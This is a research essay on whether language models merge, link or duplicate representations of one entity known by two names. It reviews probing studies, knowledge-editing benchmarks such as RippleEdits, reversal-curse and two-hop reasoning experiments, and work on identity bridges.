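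The signal could also come from how often two names appear together. Biographies often mention George Eliot and Mary Anne Evans together, while few texts mention Lady Gaga alongside Reese Witherspoon's birth name. A model could use this difference to answer most of these questions correctly without treating the two names as one person. A good control would use different people who are often mentioned together. George Eliot lived with the critic George Henry Lewes, for example, and texts about one often mention the other. If a model gave Eliot and Lewes nearly as high a margin as Eliot and Evans, its success on the ordinary pairs would not be evidence of either a merger or a link.

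The dataset would also allow a test in earlier layers, where Qwen's entity cells are. Gopal and colleagues gave Qwen each Devanagari name by itself and checked whether its activation was closer to the same name in Latin letters than to 600 other Latin names. At layer 3, this was true for 51% of one set of names and 46% of the other, far above the 0.2% expected by chance. But the test compares two spellings of one name, which also sound alike. Researchers could repeat it with two different names in the same script, checking whether "Mary Anne Evans" by itself is closest to "George Eliot". If it was at layer 3, and other pairs of equally dissimilar names also matched, any separate representation of Evans would have to be very short-lived. If the names were far apart at that layer but Qwen still recognised the pair in the prompt, the connection would have to come later, from a link or from familiarity.

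### Sentences in which the names are not interchangeable

A model that has learned that two names belong to one person must still distinguish the names when reporting what someone unaware of this believes, such as Livia in the earlier example. Philosophers call such contexts referentially opaque, because replacing a name with another name for the same thing can make a true sentence false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* illustrates this with Lois Lane, who believes that Superman can fly but does not know that he is her colleague Clark Kent.

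In 2022, Wu and colleagues tested whether a pair probe could classify whether a description had replaced a name after a verb like "speaks", where the swap preserves the meaning, or after one like "wants", where it may not. The probe fell to chance once every sentence contained both kinds of verb. Missing facts cannot explain this failure, because the experiment used only facts that the model could complete when prompted (1,606 for GPT-2 XL and 2,962 for BERT-large).

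The overall scores of about 50% hide a strong bias. With GPT-2 XL, the probe correctly classified 85.3% of the pairs that mean the same and 15.5% of those that do not, so it called most pairs equivalent regardless of which clause had changed. The similarity of the two sentences' activations also did not differ significantly between verbs like "wants" and verbs like "starts", for which the swap does not change the meaning.

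Wu and colleagues then trained the models themselves on the task. With up to 10,000 training examples, probes still did no better than chance. With many more, they approached 100%, though the researchers warn that the trained models may have found a shortcut. The researchers also changed their artificial logic language so that a symbol's value could depend on other parts of the expression. A probe on a model with the GPT-2 design then scored 79.9%, down from 98.8% but well above chance. A small transformer can therefore learn some equalities that depend on context, at least when its training data explicitly states many equalities.

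Even a perfect score on the English sentences would have revealed little about how a model connects two names, because the correct label depended only on the verb in the clause that changed. A probe could have labelled every pair correctly without access to the fact that Yuri Gagarin was the first person in space. The models are also small and old by current standards. In addition, a probe that receives one vector per sentence may miss information that the model represents at individual words.

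More recent tests of how models handle beliefs vary whether a belief is true and how the prompt expresses it, but they do not replace one of a person's names with another. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) introduced KaBLE, a benchmark that tests, among other things, whether a model can confirm what a person believes and tell James's belief from Mary's, for both true and false statements. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) extends this approach from "believe" to 18 verbs and compares instructions that require, permit or forbid fact-checking. According to the 2026 paper's summary of KaBLE, models often fail to acknowledge a user's belief when it is false.

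A test of that kind would need careful wording, because belief reports can be ambiguous. Kamath and Bradford (2023), who studied how a neural language model handles such ambiguities, use the sentence "Lilo believes an alien is on the loose." Lilo may have a particular creature in mind that happens to be an alien, or she may just think that some alien is loose. Someone who says "Livia believes that Mary Anne Evans was born in Warwickshire" may be using a name that Livia would not recognise. Asking which statements Livia herself would agree with avoids most of this ambiguity.

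Suppose a prompt says that Livia believes George Eliot was born in Warwickshire and that she has no other beliefs about where writers were born. The question is whether she would agree that Mary Anne Evans was born there.

| What else the prompt says | Right answer | If the model only matches names | If it always treats the names as interchangeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Livia has never heard of Mary Anne Evans | No | No | Yes |
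| Livia knows that George Eliot was Mary Anne Evans | Yes | No | Yes |

A model that answers both prompts correctly must be using what Livia knows, and the patching test described earlier could then show whether it does so with separate persons or with the names alone. Researchers should compare the margins for the two prompts as well as the answers, because a model as biased against answering "yes" as Qwen could answer "no" to both and appear to match only names, even if its margin rose sharply when Livia knew who George Eliot was.

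## Editing a fact under one name and asking under another

The worked example gave a prediction of the extent to which a model taught a new fact about "Tully" would apply it to "Cicero". The same test works with a fact the model already has. If Cicero's birthplace is edited, a model with a merged representation should give the new answer for Tully too, and a model with duplicated facts should give the old one.

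This test uses knowledge editing methods, which change what a model answers about one fact and are meant to leave everything else unchanged. People usually use them to correct an error or update outdated information.

### Rewriting one matrix

ROME, a widely used method from 2022, changes one weight matrix in the MLP of one layer. To make a model answer "Rome" when asked where Cicero was born, it works roughly like this:

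1. Run the model on short texts that end in "Cicero" and average the vectors that enter the matrix at the last token of the name. The average is the key, k*.
2. Use gradient descent to find an output vector, v*, that would make the model answer "Rome".
3. Change the matrix W so that it turns k* into v*:

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)uᵀ, where uᵀk* = 1

For another name with key k, the edit changes the matrix's output by (v* − Wk*) multiplied by uᵀk, so uᵀk is the share of the edit that the other name receives. The simplest choice is u = k*/(k*ᵀk*). If the keys were the activations in the toy model, Tully would then receive 9/10 of an edit to Cicero if the two names had a merged representation, and none of it if they had two unlinked ones. ROME adjusts u to give less weight to directions that are common in ordinary text, which helps keep the edit from spreading.

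An alias test with ROME therefore measures how alike two names are at one layer, along one direction, by whether the model's answer changes.

### Prince and Prince Roger Nelson

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark for checking what else changes after an edit. In one example, the edit gives the singer Prince a false sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. In the subject aliasing test, the model is then asked for the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson, Prince's full name.

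Two other tests require two-step recall. One asks for the profession of Prince's sibling, and the other asks for the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince). The second resembles stored equality, because the model has to get from that description to Prince before it can use the edited fact. If a model handled an alias the same way, questions that use the alias should be about as hard for it as questions that use the description.

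The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the benchmark's three sets of edits. MEMIT extends ROME to several layers, and MEND trains a second network to produce the weight changes.

| Method | Model | Alias | Profession of the sibling | Sibling of the founder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | At least 86.8 | 37.9 | 37.7 |
| MEND | GPT-2 XL | At least 86.8 | 17.0 | 13.6 |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 97.6 | 35.3 | 39.1 |
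| New fact stated in the prompt | GPT-3 | 100 | 89.8 | 82.2 |

In the edited GPT-2 XL, the edit carries over to aliases far better than to descriptions. A merged representation would explain this, and so would a link between the names that acts before the edited layer. With a description such as "the founder of" a record label, the model may work out who is meant only in later layers, too late for the edit to apply.

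However, Cohen and colleagues' choice of questions favours aliases. They counted only successful edits and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. If GPT-2 XL could not name a sibling of "Prince Roger Nelson" before the edit, they excluded that question. This left only aliases under which the model already knew the relevant fact.

The GPT-3 result is a different kind of evidence because the model's weights were not changed. Instead, the prompt contained an instruction to imagine that the new fact was true, followed by the question. GPT-3 may have connected the two names, or it may have repeated the only sibling mentioned in the prompt.

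### Lower scores on the same benchmark

*The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) ran several methods on 120 edits from the RippleEdits set about popular entities. It used GPT2-XL and LLaMA2-7B, which are old models. In the table, "edit" is the percentage of edits that worked under the original name, and "founder" is the type of question about the founder of Paisley Park Records.

| Method | GPT2-XL: edit | GPT2-XL: alias | GPT2-XL: founder | LLaMA2-7B: edit | LLaMA2-7B: alias | LLaMA2-7B: founder |
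|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 30 | 25 | 0 | 48 | 24 | 2 |
| ROME | 96 | 53 | 0 | 99 | 73 | 4 |
| MEMIT | 55 | 22 | 0 | 98 | 79 | 3 |
| IKE | 96 | 1 | 0 | 93 | 5 | 0 |
| SAKE | 45 | 70 | 35 | 47 | 63 | 24 |
| MEGA | 80 | 64 | 45 | 82 | 64 | 25 |

The gap between aliases and descriptions remains for ROME and MEMIT, but the alias scores are much lower. With MEMIT, GPT-2 XL scored 100% on aliases of popular entities in 2023 and 22% in the newer test. Many of MEMIT's edits failed in the newer test, which may account for part of the drop. Failed edits can't explain ROME's score of 53%, since 96% of its edits worked. The choice of questions probably matters, and the scoring may too, since Cohen and colleagues accepted an answer if the right name appeared anywhere in the next 20 tokens.

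IKE puts the new fact in the prompt along with 16 worked examples. Its alias scores are close to zero, but GPT-3 scored 100% with a simpler prompt. Neither method changes stored facts, so the difference must come from the models, the prompts or the scoring.

SAKE and MEGA change a model's activations while it runs, not its weights. For MEGA, Cao and colleagues first compared successful and failed edits made by other methods. They found that attention in the middle and later layers did most to promote the new answer, so MEGA intervenes there. MEGA learns a map from activations on prompts with the old fact to activations on prompts with the new one, and applies it at the end of a question.

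These two methods are poor tests of merging because a separate detector triggers the intervention only when a question is close enough to the edited prompt. If a question about Prince Roger Nelson triggers it, the model can give the new answer even if nothing in the model connects his names. For this benchmark, MEGA's training prompts also included ten logical implications of each edit, which may have helped it with the founder questions.

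Some of the alias scores are also hard to interpret. SAKE's alias score in GPT2-XL is higher than its score for the edits themselves. Two variants of MEGA that intervened on the MLPs succeeded on only 5.0% and 1.7% of edits, yet both scored 100% on aliases. If the alias score covers only successful edits, those scores come from about six and two edits, respectively.

### Tests that give the alias away

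*UNIEDIT* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a larger benchmark of 311,142 edits built from Wikidata, makes the alias test easier in a different way. In its example of a subject alias test, the edit reads "Geotechnical engineering (also known as geotechnics) is a specialized branch of construction engineering," and the question is about "geotechnics". Because the edit states the alias, a correct answer doesn't show that the model had already connected the two names.

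In their same-entity test, the model has to say whether two descriptions refer to the same thing, such as whether the editor of one book also edited another. The right answer is always "yes". Qwen's strong bias against "yes" showed that such a test also needs pairs for which the right answer is "no".

Chen and colleagues plot the scores for these two tests without giving numbers, but they report an overall score that combines aliases with paraphrases, reversed relations and longer chains of facts. For Llama-3.1 8B, this was 51.8% before any edit, 51.4% after ROME, 55.1% after AlphaEdit (a newer method related to ROME), and 69.0% after fine-tuning. The unedited model scores this high partly because most questions count as correct if the right tokens are among the model's five most likely predictions. SERAC scored 83.7%, but it sends relevant questions to a separate small model, so its score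 is weak evidence about how Llama represents names.

### Passing without merging, and failing despite it

"Prince" is part of "Prince Roger Nelson", and an edit could spread through the shared word. Suppose the model has two unlinked persons, with a large component s for the shared spelling and a small one, r, for the rest:

Prince = 3i1 + 2s  
Prince Roger Nelson = 3i2 + 2s + r

With the simplest choice of u, the full name receives 4/13 ≈ 0.31 of the edit, but Prince Harry would receive just as much. An edit could also be so broad that it changes the answer for musicians in general. RippleEdits does not test whether an edit spreads to other subjects, so either problem could produce a high alias score on it.

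An edit can also fail to carry over to an alias even when the model has merged the two names. In the toy model's merged case, Cicero is 3i + c and Tully is 3i + t. An edit with u = c works for Cicero, because uᵀk* = 1, but has no effect on Tully, because it uses only the direction for the spelling "Cicero" and not the shared direction i. ROME's adjustment to u may make this more likely, since it favors directions that ordinary text seldom uses, such as the one for a rare spelling. A failed alias test is therefore weak evidence against merging unless several kinds of edit fail.

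A better test would use aliases with no tokens in common, such as George Eliot and Mary Anne Evans. As with new facts, it would also need similar people as controls, to measure how much more often the edit changes answers about the alias than answers about the controls.

The aliases should also be about equally familiar to the model. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained 12 small models on a copy of Wikipedia in which they had labelled mentions of each entity, including aliases and pronouns. The labels let researchers count how often each model saw a particular name for a person. Among facts that appeared more than 1,000 times, the ones a model got right had more often appeared with both entities named explicitly. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that what a model learns about someone depends partly on how the text refers to them.

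Edits in several layers would help to separate the accounts. Suppose a merged model brings the two names together by layer 3, while a model with stored equality has a link from Tully to Cicero that acts in layer 8. If the edit applies to Cicero and the question is about Tully, the accounts predict:

| Arrangement | Edit in layer 5 | Edit in layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Merged representation | New answer | New answer |
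| Stored equality | Old answer | New answer |
| Duplicated facts | Old answer | Old answer |

If the model stores the equality as a fact, "Tully" passes through layer 5 before it shares anything with "Cicero", so the edit doesn't affect it. ROME edited LLaMA2-7B in layer 5 and scored 73% on aliases. This could mean that many names merge very early, but shared spelling could also explain the result. Repeating the test with dissimilar names would be easy and would help distinguish the two explanations.

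### Teaching a model an invented alias

Researchers can avoid shared spelling by inventing the alias. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on text in which random strings stood for famous people. Each "definition" had a tag, an alias and a name, as in "Define xyz Cleopatra". Separate examples asked about the alias, such as what xyz did, and gave the answer "Queen". One tag always came with true definitions and another with false ones.

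The second stage gave the model only definitions of new aliases. The model answered questions about these aliases more accurately when their definitions had the reliable tag. It had never been shown the facts under those aliases, so it must have used the definitions to retrieve facts it had already learned about the people. Correct answers alone would not have shown this, because a model can often guess someone's gender or occupation.

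When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked a model for the name of the person behind an alias, it did poorly if the definitions had put the name before the alias. This reversal failure looks like a one-way link, but it could also occur if a merger forms in only one of the two orders. Learning to predict "Cleopatra" after "xyz" changes what the model computes at "xyz", and may make it resemble what the model computes for Cleopatra, whereas learning to predict "xyz" after "Cleopatra" has no direct effect on the computation at "xyz".

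They also trained linear probes on the model's activations during questions about an alias, to predict whether the training data had included a definition of it. In the usual order, the probes failed, although definitions had affected the model's answers. This is slight evidence against a separate record that the model retrieves each time. The probes succeeded when the tag came between the alias and the name. With that order, the model may have learned to expect a tag right after the alias, and the probes could have detected that expectation, which has little to do with identity.

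### Codenames for real cities

A model can also work out an alias that is never stated. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi et al., 2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and five places with names like "City 50337". One of these places was Paris. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden city, so the model could not identify it from a nearby one.

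Afterwards, the model could often identify the city, its country and a typical food. To check that it wasn't just guessing, the researchers compared the probability of each right answer with its probability when the question used a different codename. GPT-3.5 consistently gave the right answer a higher probability with the right codename, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. The food answers are the strongest evidence, because none of the fine-tuning data was about food.

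The model's distance estimates were off by an average of 283 kilometres for new cities within the trained range of distances, but by more for closer cities and for the hidden city itself. If "City 50337" and "Paris" were fully interchangeable, the model should estimate the distance between them as zero. *Connecting the Dots* attributes the larger errors to distances outside the trained range, which could also affect a model that had merged the two entities.

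Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, looked inside a Gemma 3 12B model trained on this task. They fine-tuned a small set of added weights in a single layer and found that these weights added nearly the same direction at every token they examined. They then replaced the weights with one trained vector, which they added only at the codename's tokens. For Tokyo, this worked to some extent in layers 14 to 16.

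They also tried a vector that needed no training, the average activation for the real city's name minus the activation for the codename. Adding it brings the codename's activation close to the city's own, artificially merging the two. This worked well in early layers, so the model can retrieve a city's facts for a codename if the codename's activation resembles the city's.

Wang and colleagues report that the learned vectors were usually very different from the handmade ones, and that repeated training runs produced vectors unlike each other. The similarities they plot are for a related task with codenames for mathematical functions, so the difference may be larger or smaller for cities.

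A low cosine similarity does not rule out a shared representation. In the toy model, suppose the handmade vector is 3i and the learned one is 3i + 10z, where z is a direction that later layers ignore. Their similarity is 0.29, but both give the codename the same person component. The learned vectors might instead work as a link that causes later layers to look up the city. To tell which is true, researchers could swap the learned and handmade vectors only within the directions that affect answers about the city.

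Linear probes can also detect whether a model learned an invented alias early or late in training. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B in six stages, each with facts about different famous people under random aliases. Probes distinguished aliases from the first and last stages with more than 90% accuracy, even for aliases they had not been trained on. After 30 more rounds of training on all the data mixed together, accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

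Two aliases for one person could have different activations only because the model learned them at different times, and a pair probe might then fail to match them. The probe might also wrongly match two different people whose aliases the model learned together. An experiment should teach the real alias and the control aliases in the same training stage, and balance the stages across matching and non-matching pairs.

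The codename experiments all test facts that the model had before it learned the alias. To extend them to edited facts, researchers could teach the model that City 50337 is Paris, then change a fact under "Paris" and ask about it under the codename. A second edit, made under the codename and tested under "Paris", would show whether edits carry over in both directions. The two names have no spelling in common, and the researchers would know exactly how the model had learned that they refer to the same city.

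## Training experiments on identity facts, reversal and two-step recall

A model that learns in training that two expressions stand for one person may be able to recall the second when given the first, but not the reverse. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name came first in 30 of the facts, and the description came first in another 30. Each fact had 30 paraphrases, all in the same order. The table shows how often the model answered correctly afterwards.

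| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

When a question gave the description, the model assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one. Training it on other celebrities' facts in both orders did not help, and neither did a dataset more than ten times as large. But models could easily reverse a sentence that was in the prompt. A similar failure seemed to occur with facts learned from ordinary text. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

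The sentence about Daphne Barrington states an identity. If training had merged the name and the description, both would lead to the same state, from which the model could retrieve whatever it had learned about the person. Instead, GPT-3 seems to have learned a one-way association from the name to the description, like the link in the toy model.

However, the reversed question also requires the model to produce a name. A model could recognise that the director is the person it knows as Daphne Barrington and still be unable to recall her name, especially if the name always came first in training. A more informative test would teach the model that Daphne Barrington keeps bees, and then ask whether the director of the film keeps bees. Berglund and colleagues did not run such a test.

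Later work reduced the reversal curse. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping the words within names in their normal order, and the models did far better on reversed questions. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. Both results could occur without merged entities, because a model could learn a second association in the other direction.

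### One person as subject and as answer

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, argue that the reversal curse comes from a failure to connect two representations of the same entity. A model reading "Mary Stone's husband is" represents Mary Stone in its lower layers as the subject, but when it completes "Tom Smith's wife is", it represents her in its upper layers as the answer. If these representations are largely unrelated, learning one sentence does not help the model complete the other.

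To test this, they first trained transformers on facts without names. Each entity and relation had a single learned vector, and the relations included six opposite pairs, like "wife of" and "husband of". The training data contained every fact in both directions for some entities and in only one direction for others. The models then had to supply the missing direction. Their mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, was between 0.81 and 0.98.

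Wang and Sun then gave every entity a name made of two tokens, like a first name and a surname. Standard transformers now scored 0.0% at every depth. They could learn the rule for reversing a fact, but not when they had to read and write names.

The researchers next tried a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which makes its predictions in terms of internal vectors:

1. The lower layers turn the tokens of a name into one vector.
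2. The upper layers take the vectors for a subject and a relation and predict the vector for the answer.
3. Training rewards a prediction for being close to the vector that the lower layers produce for the right name, and far from those for other names.

The vector that represents Mary Stone as a subject is therefore also the vector the model is trained to produce when she is the answer. This model could reverse facts, but it did worse with more layers or when more people shared a first name or surname. In deeper models, performance could drop to near zero when 20 people shared each first name and each surname.

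Wang and Sun attribute this drop to "entanglement", in which learning about one person changes the vector for another. Suppose α and β are the activations inside an MLP for two names, and training on a fact about the second person produces the gradient g. With step size η, and ignoring some details, the two people's vectors change by

second person: −η(β·β)g  
first person: −η(α·β)g

If α = (1, 1, 0) and β = (0, 1, 1), the first person's vector moves half as far as the second's, only because their names activate some of the same neurons. An experiment that teaches a fact about "Prince" and asks about "Prince Roger Nelson" could pick up this accidental sharing. There should be much less of it between "Cicero" and "Tully", which have no tokens in common.

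Replacing part of the lower layers with a memory layer, a very wide layer in which only a few units are active at once, improved performance considerably. The memory layer did not help in a standard transformer, so it works only when the same vector serves both roles. But Wang and Sun point out that this layer, which is part of their best model for reversing facts, relies on each name standing for a different entity and would hinder the learning of aliases, where two names mean the same thing.

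Goodman and Recanati argued that some sameness must be built into how a mind stores its beliefs. These experiments suggest that standard transformers lack some of this built-in sameness, since they can represent even a single name differently when reading it and when predicting it. If so, training on "Tully is Cicero" might connect Tully only to Cicero as an answer, and not to the representation the model uses to retrieve facts about Cicero.

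### Using one fact to reach another

The same problem arises in two-step recall, when a model answers from two stored facts without writing out the step between them. To name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", it has to recall that John Lennon performed the song and then that Yoko Ono was his spouse. Lennon, the bridge entity, is the output of the first lookup and the input to the second, so the second lookup can fail if the model represents him differently in these two roles.

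If a model stores the identity of Tully and Cicero like any other fact, answering a question about Tully by way of Cicero is also two-step recall and should be about as unreliable as other two-step recall. Models have improved at such recall but still often fail. According to *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of questions that needed two facts and 3.9% of those that needed three, while Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% and 34%. If a model did as well on two-step questions that used an alias as on those that used the usual name, the alias would probably not be adding a step.

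### Teaching a model that Bea is Bea

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, tried to fix two-step recall by changing only the training data. Their data consisted of symbols structured like "Ann's boss is Bea" and "Bea's city is Cork". For every bridge entity, such as Bea, they added an identity bridge, a training example with that entity as both the input and the answer. They then asked for the city of Ann's boss, although the training data contained no two-step questions.

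Without identity bridges, the models failed the task. In one test, the researchers took a GPT-2 model's activation for "Ann's boss" and substituted it for the activation for "Bea" in the question about Bea's city. The model never gave the right city. With identity bridges, GPT-2 and small models in the style of Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma reached close to 100% accuracy on the simplest version of the task, where each person has only one relation, such as "boss".

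An identity bridge looks like the premise "Cicero = Cicero", which Goodman and Recanati thought could not do the work of built-in sameness. But the model doesn't seem to use it as a premise. Lin and colleagues explain its effect with a one-layer model in which every token in the question adds a fixed amount to the score of each possible answer. In this invented example, a second boss, Eve, lives in Delhi:

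| Token | Bea | Eve | Cork | Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bea | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| boss | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| city | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Ann + boss + city | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

The identity bridge requires "Bea" to raise the score of Bea, and the fact about her city requires it to raise the score of Cork. The fact about Ann's boss requires "Ann" to raise the score of Bea. Gradient descent tends to find solutions that reuse the same pattern, so "Ann" also raises the score of Cork, and the model answers the two-step question correctly. Without the identity bridge, "Ann" could add 2 to the score of Bea alone, and "Bea" could add 2 to the score of Cork alone. The model would still get both facts right, but Cork and Delhi would tie at 4 on the two-step question.

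In this example, the model has learned to associate Ann directly with Cork, without looking up Bea. This shortcut would also make it answer "Cork" if asked for Ann's own city. Lin and colleagues found signs of the same shortcut in pretrained models after fine-tuning them on single facts from TwoHopFact, a set of 45,595 prompts introduced in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024). When the models answered a two-step question correctly, they also tended to give the author's birthplace after a prompt like "the novel was born in the city of", which does not mention an author.

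With identity bridges, accuracy fell steadily as the number of relations like "boss" rose from one to nine. When the researchers removed or corrupted some of the bridges, accuracy closely followed the share left intact, so the model seems to need a separate example for each entity rather than learning a general rule that an entity is the same as input and as output. On questions that chained three facts, the one-layer model failed until its training also included two-step questions.

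Starting with smaller weights, or penalising large ones more heavily during training, helped on the harder tasks. With these changes, the activation for "Ann's boss" also moved closer to the one for "Bea" through the layers, which it did not do in the standard GPT-2. High accuracy on the easy task therefore doesn't show that the model represents Ann's boss and Bea in the same way.

### When the vectors align

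Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026) proved in *Feature Resemblance* that training a simplified transformer with identity examples makes the vectors for Ann and Bea point in almost the same direction. Without identity examples, the vectors stay almost perpendicular, and the model does no better than chance on two-step questions, although it has learned each individual fact.

The proof depends on several simplifying assumptions. All tokens start with perpendicular vectors, and each prompt has only two tokens. The model has one attention layer followed by a linear layer, and training adjusts the attention layer first and the linear layer afterwards. Initial weights and learning steps are small, the vectors are very long, and the identity examples and the facts like "Ann's boss is Bea" appear more often than the facts about cities. Xu and colleagues also trained a one-layer model and GPT-2, with similar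 results:

| Model | Identity examples | Similarity of the two vectors | Two-step questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer | Yes | 0.91 | 100% |
| One-layer | No | 0.01 | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 | Yes | 0.96 | 99.7% |
| GPT-2 | No | 0.02 | 0% |

The aligned vectors belong to Ann and her boss, who are different people. The two-step question in these experiments also leaves out "boss", so the input contains only "Ann" and "city", and the researchers count Cork as correct. This is the shortcut again, and it shows that training can raise the similarity of two entities to 0.96 without the model treating them as identical in any useful sense. For GPT-2, the researchers measured similarity in the last layer, where two inputs that call for the same answer should have similar vectors anyway.

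The shortcut wrongly gives Ann her boss's city, but it gives the right result for an alias, because everything true of Cicero is also true of Tully. If we replace "Ann's boss is Bea" with "Tully is Cicero", the theorem predicts that Tully's vector will align with Cicero's, which would amount to a merged representation. The small model trained on logic statements such as a=b fits this prediction, since it too needed trivial statements such as a=a.

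The order of training matters too. In a second set of theorems, two things share a property, such as a chair and a sofa both being for resting, and the model learns that one of them is furniture. The model extends this to the other if it learns the shared property first, but not if it learns part of the similarity last. The proof for the second case freezes the attention layer before that last stage, so the vectors cannot align. Order still mattered when Xu and colleagues trained all of GPT-2 throughout, and the model succeeded 100% of the time in the first case and 0.7% in the second. The gap was smaller in a pretrained model, Qwen-3-8B, at 75% and 34%.

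Order had a similar effect on Anderson's human subjects. A language model has often learned a lot about Cicero before it first encounters "Tully". If aliases work like the shared properties in these experiments, learning about Cicero first makes a merger less likely.

### Two descriptions, one state

"Ann's boss" and "Dan's neighbour" may both describe Bea. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, tested whether a transformer represents different descriptions of the same entity in the same way. They trained an 8-layer model from scratch on 40,000 facts about 2,000 symbolic entities, along with 273,600 two-step questions. They left 5% of the facts out of the two-step questions, so the model saw those facts only on their own.

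One experiment used two-step questions that began with a description, such as "Ann's boss", where Ann's boss is Bea. It replaced the activation for Bea at layer 5 with one from another fact about her, such as "Dan's neighbour is Bea". Early in training, this usually made the model answer incorrectly. Later, the model usually still answered correctly, and this change coincided with its learning to answer new two-step questions. Replacing the activation with noise lowered accuracy, so the model was using the activation at that position.

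This is good evidence for a merged representation of descriptions. By the end of training, different descriptions of Bea led to a state that the model could use regardless of which description it had read. But the name "Bea" produced a different state. The cosine similarity between the layer 5 state for the description and the layer 1 state for the name was −0.003. Perpendicular vectors can still carry the same information in different forms, but the model's errors suggest that it could not convert between the two forms.

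The model answered new two-step questions when the second fact had appeared in other two-step questions, even if the first fact was reserved. When the second fact was reserved, accuracy stayed near chance. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how the model learns single facts. When it reads "Bea's city", its lower layers find Cork and its upper layers only turn that into an output. In a two-step question, the upper layers must find Cork, starting from an internal state for Bea. They can do this only for facts they were trained to retrieve this way.

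The researchers then made the upper and lower halves of the model share the same weights, so that the text passed through the same four layers twice. The similarity between the description's state and the name's rose from −0.003 to 0.81. Accuracy rose to 97% when only the second fact was reserved and to 84% when both were. With facts written in ordinary language, accuracy was 79% and 66%, respectively. An architecture that forces the model to use one format for both roles can therefore provide much of the benefit of identity bridges without extra training examples.

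These results may also help explain why edited facts carried over to aliases much more often than to descriptions like "the founder of Paisley Park Records". A model that works out who a description refers to only in later layers may need the person's facts in a second form.

### Invented and real bridge entities

Large models have failed in a similar way when researchers taught them new facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 pairs of facts about invented people. In one pair, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in the city of Showing. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included a two-step question, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", with its answer.

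On the other 243 pairs, the models could recall each fact by itself, and most answered the two-step questions well when they could write out the intermediate step. Without writing it out, they did no better than chance. Training the first facts into Llama's lower layers and the second facts into higher layers did not help, although this put the facts in the right order for two successive lookups. A training signal that pushed the activation at the end of "Russ's spouse" towards Hay did not help either.

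The results were different when the bridge entity was real. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who had created that person's favourite language. Across 17 such datasets, the model answered about 20% of two-step questions correctly without writing out the bridge entity. It knew only about 65% of the second facts, so it combined the facts in roughly three in ten of the cases where it could have.

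Balesni and colleagues suggest that the model's representation of Hay as the answer to one question doesn't work as the input to another. Real entities may avoid this problem because ordinary text uses them in both roles many times. Lin and colleagues similarly think that pretraining supplies identity bridges, and support this by showing that OLMo models can repeat the name of a bridge entity. But being able to copy a word from the prompt is evidently not enough, because Llama 3 8B can presumably repeat "Hay" just as easily and still failed.

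In the comments on a blog post about the paper, also called *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, the researchers say they have no good explanation for the difference. One reader suggests that a model forms a single representation of something only when that thing is a hub for many inferences, and Hay appears in only two facts. The reader later trained small models on sets of six associated items, such as a country, a colour and an animal, using 12 of the 30 possible directed pairs in each set. A Pythia model learned to complete pairs it had not seen, and the activations for each set formed clusters. The report is informal, and a Gemma model trained with a lighter method failed at the same task, but the Pythia result suggests that several partial associations can together produce something like a merger.

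*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* measured how much models of different sizes could learn, and found that two-step recall seems to require a model to learn each fact twice. Facts would then be duplicated even under a single name, with one copy for when the model reads "Bea" and another for when it reaches Bea through another fact. A model that stored "Tully is Cicero" as an ordinary fact would need the second kind of copy for everything it knew about Cicero. Storing an alias this way would take a lot of capacity, especially for someone with many names.

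### From identity examples to an alias

Training on identity examples can align representations in small models, at least when the facts are simple and each entity has its own example. None of these experiments shows that training on "Cicero is Tully" has this effect in a large model. Such a model probably already has detailed representations of Cicero, unlike the perpendicular vectors in the theorems, and is trained on the sentence along with billions of others. Ordinary text also rarely includes the statement "Cicero is Cicero", although frequent mentions of him as both subject and answer might have the same effect.

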